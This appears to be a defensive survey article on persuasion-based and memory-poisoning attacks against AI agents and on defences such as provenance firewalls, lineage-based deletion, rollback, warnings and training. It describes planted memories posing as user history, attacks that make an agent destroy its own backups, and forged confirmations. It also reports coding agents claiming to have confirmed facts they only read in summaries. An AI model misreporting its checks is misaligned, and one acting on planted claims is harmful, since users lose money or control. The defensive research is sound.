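A persuasion-based attack tries to change what an agent does through ordinary-looking claims and appeals. It differs from prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines as instructions placed in outside content to make a model do something its user didn't ask for. For example, an email with a hidden instruction to buy from a certain supplier is a prompt injection. An email falsely reporting that the supplier passed a safety audit contains no instruction, but it may lead to the same purchase.

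Many real attacks combine the two. OpenAI describes a 2025 email that surrounded its instructions with plausible office business and a false claim that the assistant was authorised to carry them out. It worked in half of the tests. Filters that screen incoming text usually miss such emails, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie. Jeong and colleagues add that a persuasive message may be unrelated to the agent's task and so contain nothing that a filter for suspicious instructions would detect.

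### How long an attack needs to last

Some attacks succeed if they influence one decision, while others have to last for a session or for many.

| Lifetime needed | What the influence must outlast | What the defender must undo or discard |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | Nothing | The action, such as a payment |
| One session | Later turns, corrections and perhaps compaction | The transcript, its summaries and any files written since exposure |
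| Many sessions | The end of the session, through a saved note | Saved notes and everything derived from them |

The research organisation MITRE lists the two longer-lasting kinds of change in its catalogue of attack techniques. *Thread* covers changes that persist for the rest of a chat thread, and *Memory* covers changes that carry over into future chats. Closing the window doesn't end a *Thread* change, because the user can return to the same thread days later.

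An attacker who needs only one decision doesn't need the persuasion to last. If an agent pays a false invoice and changes its mind a turn later, the money is still gone. The defence therefore has to work before or during the action. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and limits how much the worker can pay out. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard that detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, then blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm. This limits the damage no matter how the attacker persuaded the agent.

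If an attack lasts one session, restarting with a clean transcript is safer than adding a correction, because a correction leaves the false claim in the context. The defender also has to check what the agent saved before the restart.

An attack across many sessions works only if the agent saves the claim, as in Zhang and colleagues' heartbeat experiments. Defenders therefore need to monitor what enters memory, even when the agent shows no sign of having acted on it.

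### Tests that end too soon

A correct final answer doesn't show what influenced the agent. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the evidence that supports a conclusion from the events that led to it. A false memory can cause an action without supporting it. Jeong and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a sound-looking report on diabetes treatments but consults fewer sources because of an earlier, unrelated argument, though in their experiments agents visited more pages after persuasion than after a neutral conversation. Someone who read only the report couldn't detect either change.

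Testing an agent straight after exposure can overstate the danger if the new stance would have faded within a few turns, and understate it if the agent has saved something harmful but hasn't used it yet. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, found an example of the second problem. They had Qwen2.5-3B write memories from outside content that attackers controlled, then gave the agent a later task. Only 8 percent of the attacks led to an unauthorised action in that task. But 99 percent of the memories presented the outside content as the user's own history or an established procedure, so they could still have led to unauthorised actions in a different task or with a more compliant model.

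Testing whether planted content still influences an agent after a clean-up requires a control group that never saw it. Without one, a tester couldn't tell whether an agent that still recommends a well-known supplier is influenced by the planted content or would have recommended the supplier anyway. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark, After-DeleteBench, that includes such a control group and measures whether an agent can reconstruct deleted information, writes it back into memory, or recalls it in a later session. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) also includes attacks designed to interfere with the clean-up.

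### Removing the conclusions as well as the text

OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). Defenders therefore also need a way to recover from successful attacks, and deleting the injected text is often not enough.

*Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a user who mentions a secret code to an agent. The agent summarises the conversation, and a week later it writes a profile entry from the summary. Deleting the user's message leaves the code in both. In a test on 128 sessions, someone with access to all the agent's files could recover 35 of 35 secrets after ordinary deletion. The paper proposes encrypting each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote that memory. Destroying one message's key then makes every memory derived from that message unreadable, and the same search recovered no secrets. The test concerned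 private information, but a false claim can spread through the same chain of summaries.

This method also destroys memories that owe nothing to the deleted message. If a memory was written from f messages and each has a probability p of later deletion, then

probability that the memory survives ≈ (1 − p)^f.

If 1 percent of messages are deleted, a memory drawn from 20 messages has about an 82 percent chance of surviving, and one drawn from 50 has about a 61 percent chance. *MemLineage* (2026) tries to keep more memories by estimating how much each source contributed to a memory and restricting only sensitive uses of memories with untrusted origins. Both methods need the agent to record a memory's sources when it writes the memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that systems whose summaries leave out details have already lost this record.

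Deletion works well when the defender knows which entry to delete. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the planted entry and repeating the search restored normal behaviour in over 90 percent of cases. Finding the entry is harder. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven recovery procedures on a memory that contained planted entries. Removing everything from untrusted sources scored highest on the paper's measure of recovery, at 0.64. Detectors for suspicious content scored 0.036, about the same as doing nothing, because the planted entries were false but plausible. No automatic procedure could remove a harmful instruction from an otherwise true memory without also deleting the true part, so the tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

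Rolling back to an earlier state removes the need to search for individual entries, but the defender still has to find out when the attack began. *ElephantAgent* (2026) tested this in ten short sessions that each included a planted notice. GPT-6 Astra reviewed the record, identified the right step every time and raised no false alarms in ten clean sessions. The program then restored the state from before the notice in all ten cases, whereas the notice persisted in all ten trials of the unprotected version. However, the reviewing model looked for instructions that departed from what the user wanted, and a persuasion-based attack may contain none.

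Rollback also discards legitimate work. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), every successful restoration in the main test removed the one legitimate update made since the backup. The backups had to be kept where the agent couldn't reach them, because some attacks used the agent to destroy its own backups.

Ordinary users have fewer options. Microsoft advises them to review an assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognise and clear the memory from time to time. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but this is less reliable. Woolford and Suzuki's coding agents sometimes reported confirming things they had only read in a summary.

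### Limiting a memory to the authority of its source

Xu and colleagues' Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall assumes that false claims will get into memory and limits what they can authorise. The program around the model labels each piece of information with one of six levels of authority, which are, from lowest to highest, unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. When the model combines several sources into a memory,

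authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it.

Before the agent acts, a fixed rule compares the memory's authority with the risk of the action. External information is enough for looking something up, but opening a page requires support from the user's history. Purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects require a recorded confirmation from the user. The rule ignores the memory's wording, so a web page can't gain authority by including the words "the user has confirmed this".

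The table shows results for memories written by Qwen2.5-14B in constructed scenarios and for a small test website where actions had real effects.

| Defence | Scenarios: attacks that succeeded | Scenarios: legitimate actions completed | Website: attacks that succeeded | Website: legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Content filter | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0% |
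| Rule without reliable source records | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full firewall | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The perfect scores mainly show that the program applies its rule correctly, because the rule checks for a recorded confirmation, which all the legitimate actions had and the attacks didn't. There were also only 12 legitimate actions in the scenarios and five on the website. A more informative result is that adding readable notes about sources to the memories, without the rule, didn't help. Attacks on agents with Qwen2.5-3B's memories then succeeded 97 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for ordinary memories.

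The firewall depends on accurate labels. When 20 percent of the source records were missing, the agent completed only 81 percent of legitimate actions, because the rule treats missing information as untrusted. About 9 percent of attacks succeeded when Xu and colleagues forged 10 percent of the confirmations, and about 11 percent succeeded when they understated the risk of 10 percent of actions. They didn't measure how often real users would have to confirm actions, or whether users would start to approve requests without reading them.

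For persuasion, a bigger gap is that the agent can still use external claims as information. A planted memory that a company is trustworthy can't authorise a purchase, but it can affect which company the agent recommends. If the user then confirms the purchase, the firewall will correctly record that the user approved it.

### Storing claims with their evidence

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MEMIR, a memory system that tries to keep track of sources in everything the agent recalls, not just in risky actions. Its design draws on the psychology of source monitoring. MEMIR stores exact passages from conversations, search cues such as names and dates, and claims a model drew from the passages. Only claims can serve as facts, and each must link to at least one supporting passage. If a search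 finds a passage with no linked claim, the system discards it. The model that writes the answer receives the claims with their evidence and is told to report insufficient evidence if they don't settle the question.

On BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about very long conversations, MEMIR averaged 48.3 points and the next best system 40.7. It scored 32.3 on questions about contradictions, against 20.6 for the next best, and 37.5 on questions it should have declined to answer, against 25.0. A score of 37.5 is still poor for a system designed to recognise missing evidence. On LoCoMo, another test of long-term memory, MEMIR led in most categories but did worse than some rivals on questions that require combining several facts. With GPT-4.1-mini, a judge model gave it 70.2 points on these and the best rival 74.8. MEMIR's strict link between claims and passages may make it harder to combine scattered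 information, though the scores alone don't establish this.

Jin and colleagues tested MEMIR's accuracy but didn't test its resistance to attack. MEMIR checks only that someone made a claim, so it would count a false statement in an email as supported by the email itself. Because MEMIR links each claim to its source passages, a person or program could later find every claim drawn from that email, provided the model recorded the right passages.

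### Warnings and inoculation

Inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s, proposes that a message can build resistance to persuasion as a vaccine builds resistance to disease. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) describes an inoculation message as one that warns people that someone will try to persuade them, then gives them arguments or tools to resist. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that found reliable effects in people, including some protection against arguments the message hadn't covered.

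Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both parts on five language models in *Beyond Belief*. They wrote 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and changed schedules, and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. The model first rated how credible a notice was, then received a user's request to act on it. In separate trials, each model received a plain warning about misinformation or a fuller inoculation message with examples and refutations. The table shows how often the models acted on the notices. The inoculation figures are for messages whose examples matched the style of the false notices.

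| Model | False, no defence | False, warning | False, inoculation | Genuine, no defence | Genuine, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 63% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 79% | 82% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 57% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 11% | 89% | 48% |

The warning helped four of the five models. The fuller message, which added the second half of the human method, was no better for any of them. One reason may be that recognising a false notice didn't reliably stop the models from acting on it. They acted on 27 to 99 percent of the false notices they had rated as untrustworthy. The models also lacked the information to check many of the notices about schedules.

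The warning made Gemini more cautious about genuine notices as well as false ones. It prevented 22 harmful actions per 100 false notices but blocked 41 legitimate actions per 100 genuine notices. If 1 notice in 100 were false, then across 10,000 notices the warning would prevent 22 harmful actions and block about 4,060 legitimate ones, or roughly 185 for each harmful action prevented. That may be worthwhile for large bank transfers but not for calendar changes.

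Asking the model for a credibility rating before it acted worked as a defence. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points, and Gemini's rose from 29 to 48 percent. A test that always asks for the model's opinion first will therefore make an agent look safer than it is in ordinary use.

Kanaan and colleagues tested only immediate effects, so nobody knows how long a warning's protection lasts. The warning is text in the context, so distractor turns could weaken it and compaction could remove it. Reminders can restore some weakened instructions, but each one might also make the agent refuse legitimate requests more often. An experiment could measure both effects by varying the number of unrelated exchanges between the warning and the notice.

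### Training models to accept good corrections

Protection trained into the weights carries over to new sessions, so it should outlast a warning. Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to refuse 249 false notices and act on 249 genuine ones, then tested them on 204 attacks adapted from real misinformation and scam messages. When the models rated credibility before acting, harmful actions fell from 78 to 27 percent in Llama and from 87 to 16 percent in Gemma. Llama still completed 97 percent of legitimate requests, while Gemma's rate fell from 98 to 84 percent.

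The protection was weaker when the models acted without rating the message first. Llama then took the harmful action 71 percent of the time, and the result varied widely between training runs. Storing a defence in the weights doesn't guarantee it will work in every context. Control models trained only on genuine notices acted on nearly all of the attacks (97 to 99 percent). Training an agent only to be helpful with ordinary messages can apparently make it easier to deceive.

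An agent that ignores everything it is told is immune to persuasion-based attacks but useless, because it can't learn that a meeting has moved, a supplier has closed or its own answer is wrong. Xu and colleagues' rule without source records did roughly this, blocking every attack and every legitimate action. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how often the agent accepts true information.

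*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) measures the share of right answers that a model abandons under persuasion and the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The model first answers a question, and a persuader then spends several turns arguing against the answer if it is right or for a correction if it is wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy was only 27 percent after three turns of misleading persuasion.

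The study also compared two sets of training examples. The first, Resist, rewarded the model for rejecting misleading arguments, so a model could do well by rejecting every argument, sound or not. The second, Holistic, also rewarded it for answering correctly before any persuasion and for giving way when the persuader was right. The model then had to consider what the argument said, because it couldn't earn the reward by always agreeing or always refusing.

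A model often can't check a claim about a schedule or a bank account, so better judgement won't settle every case. But a developer can let an agent use an unconfirmed claim for some purposes and not others. Suppose an email gives a supplier's new bank details. The agent could mention the change in its next summary, mark it as unconfirmed in memory and refuse to send money until the user or a second source confirms it. It would still act on a true correction, though later, and a false one would have little effect unless the attacker also deceived whoever confirms it.
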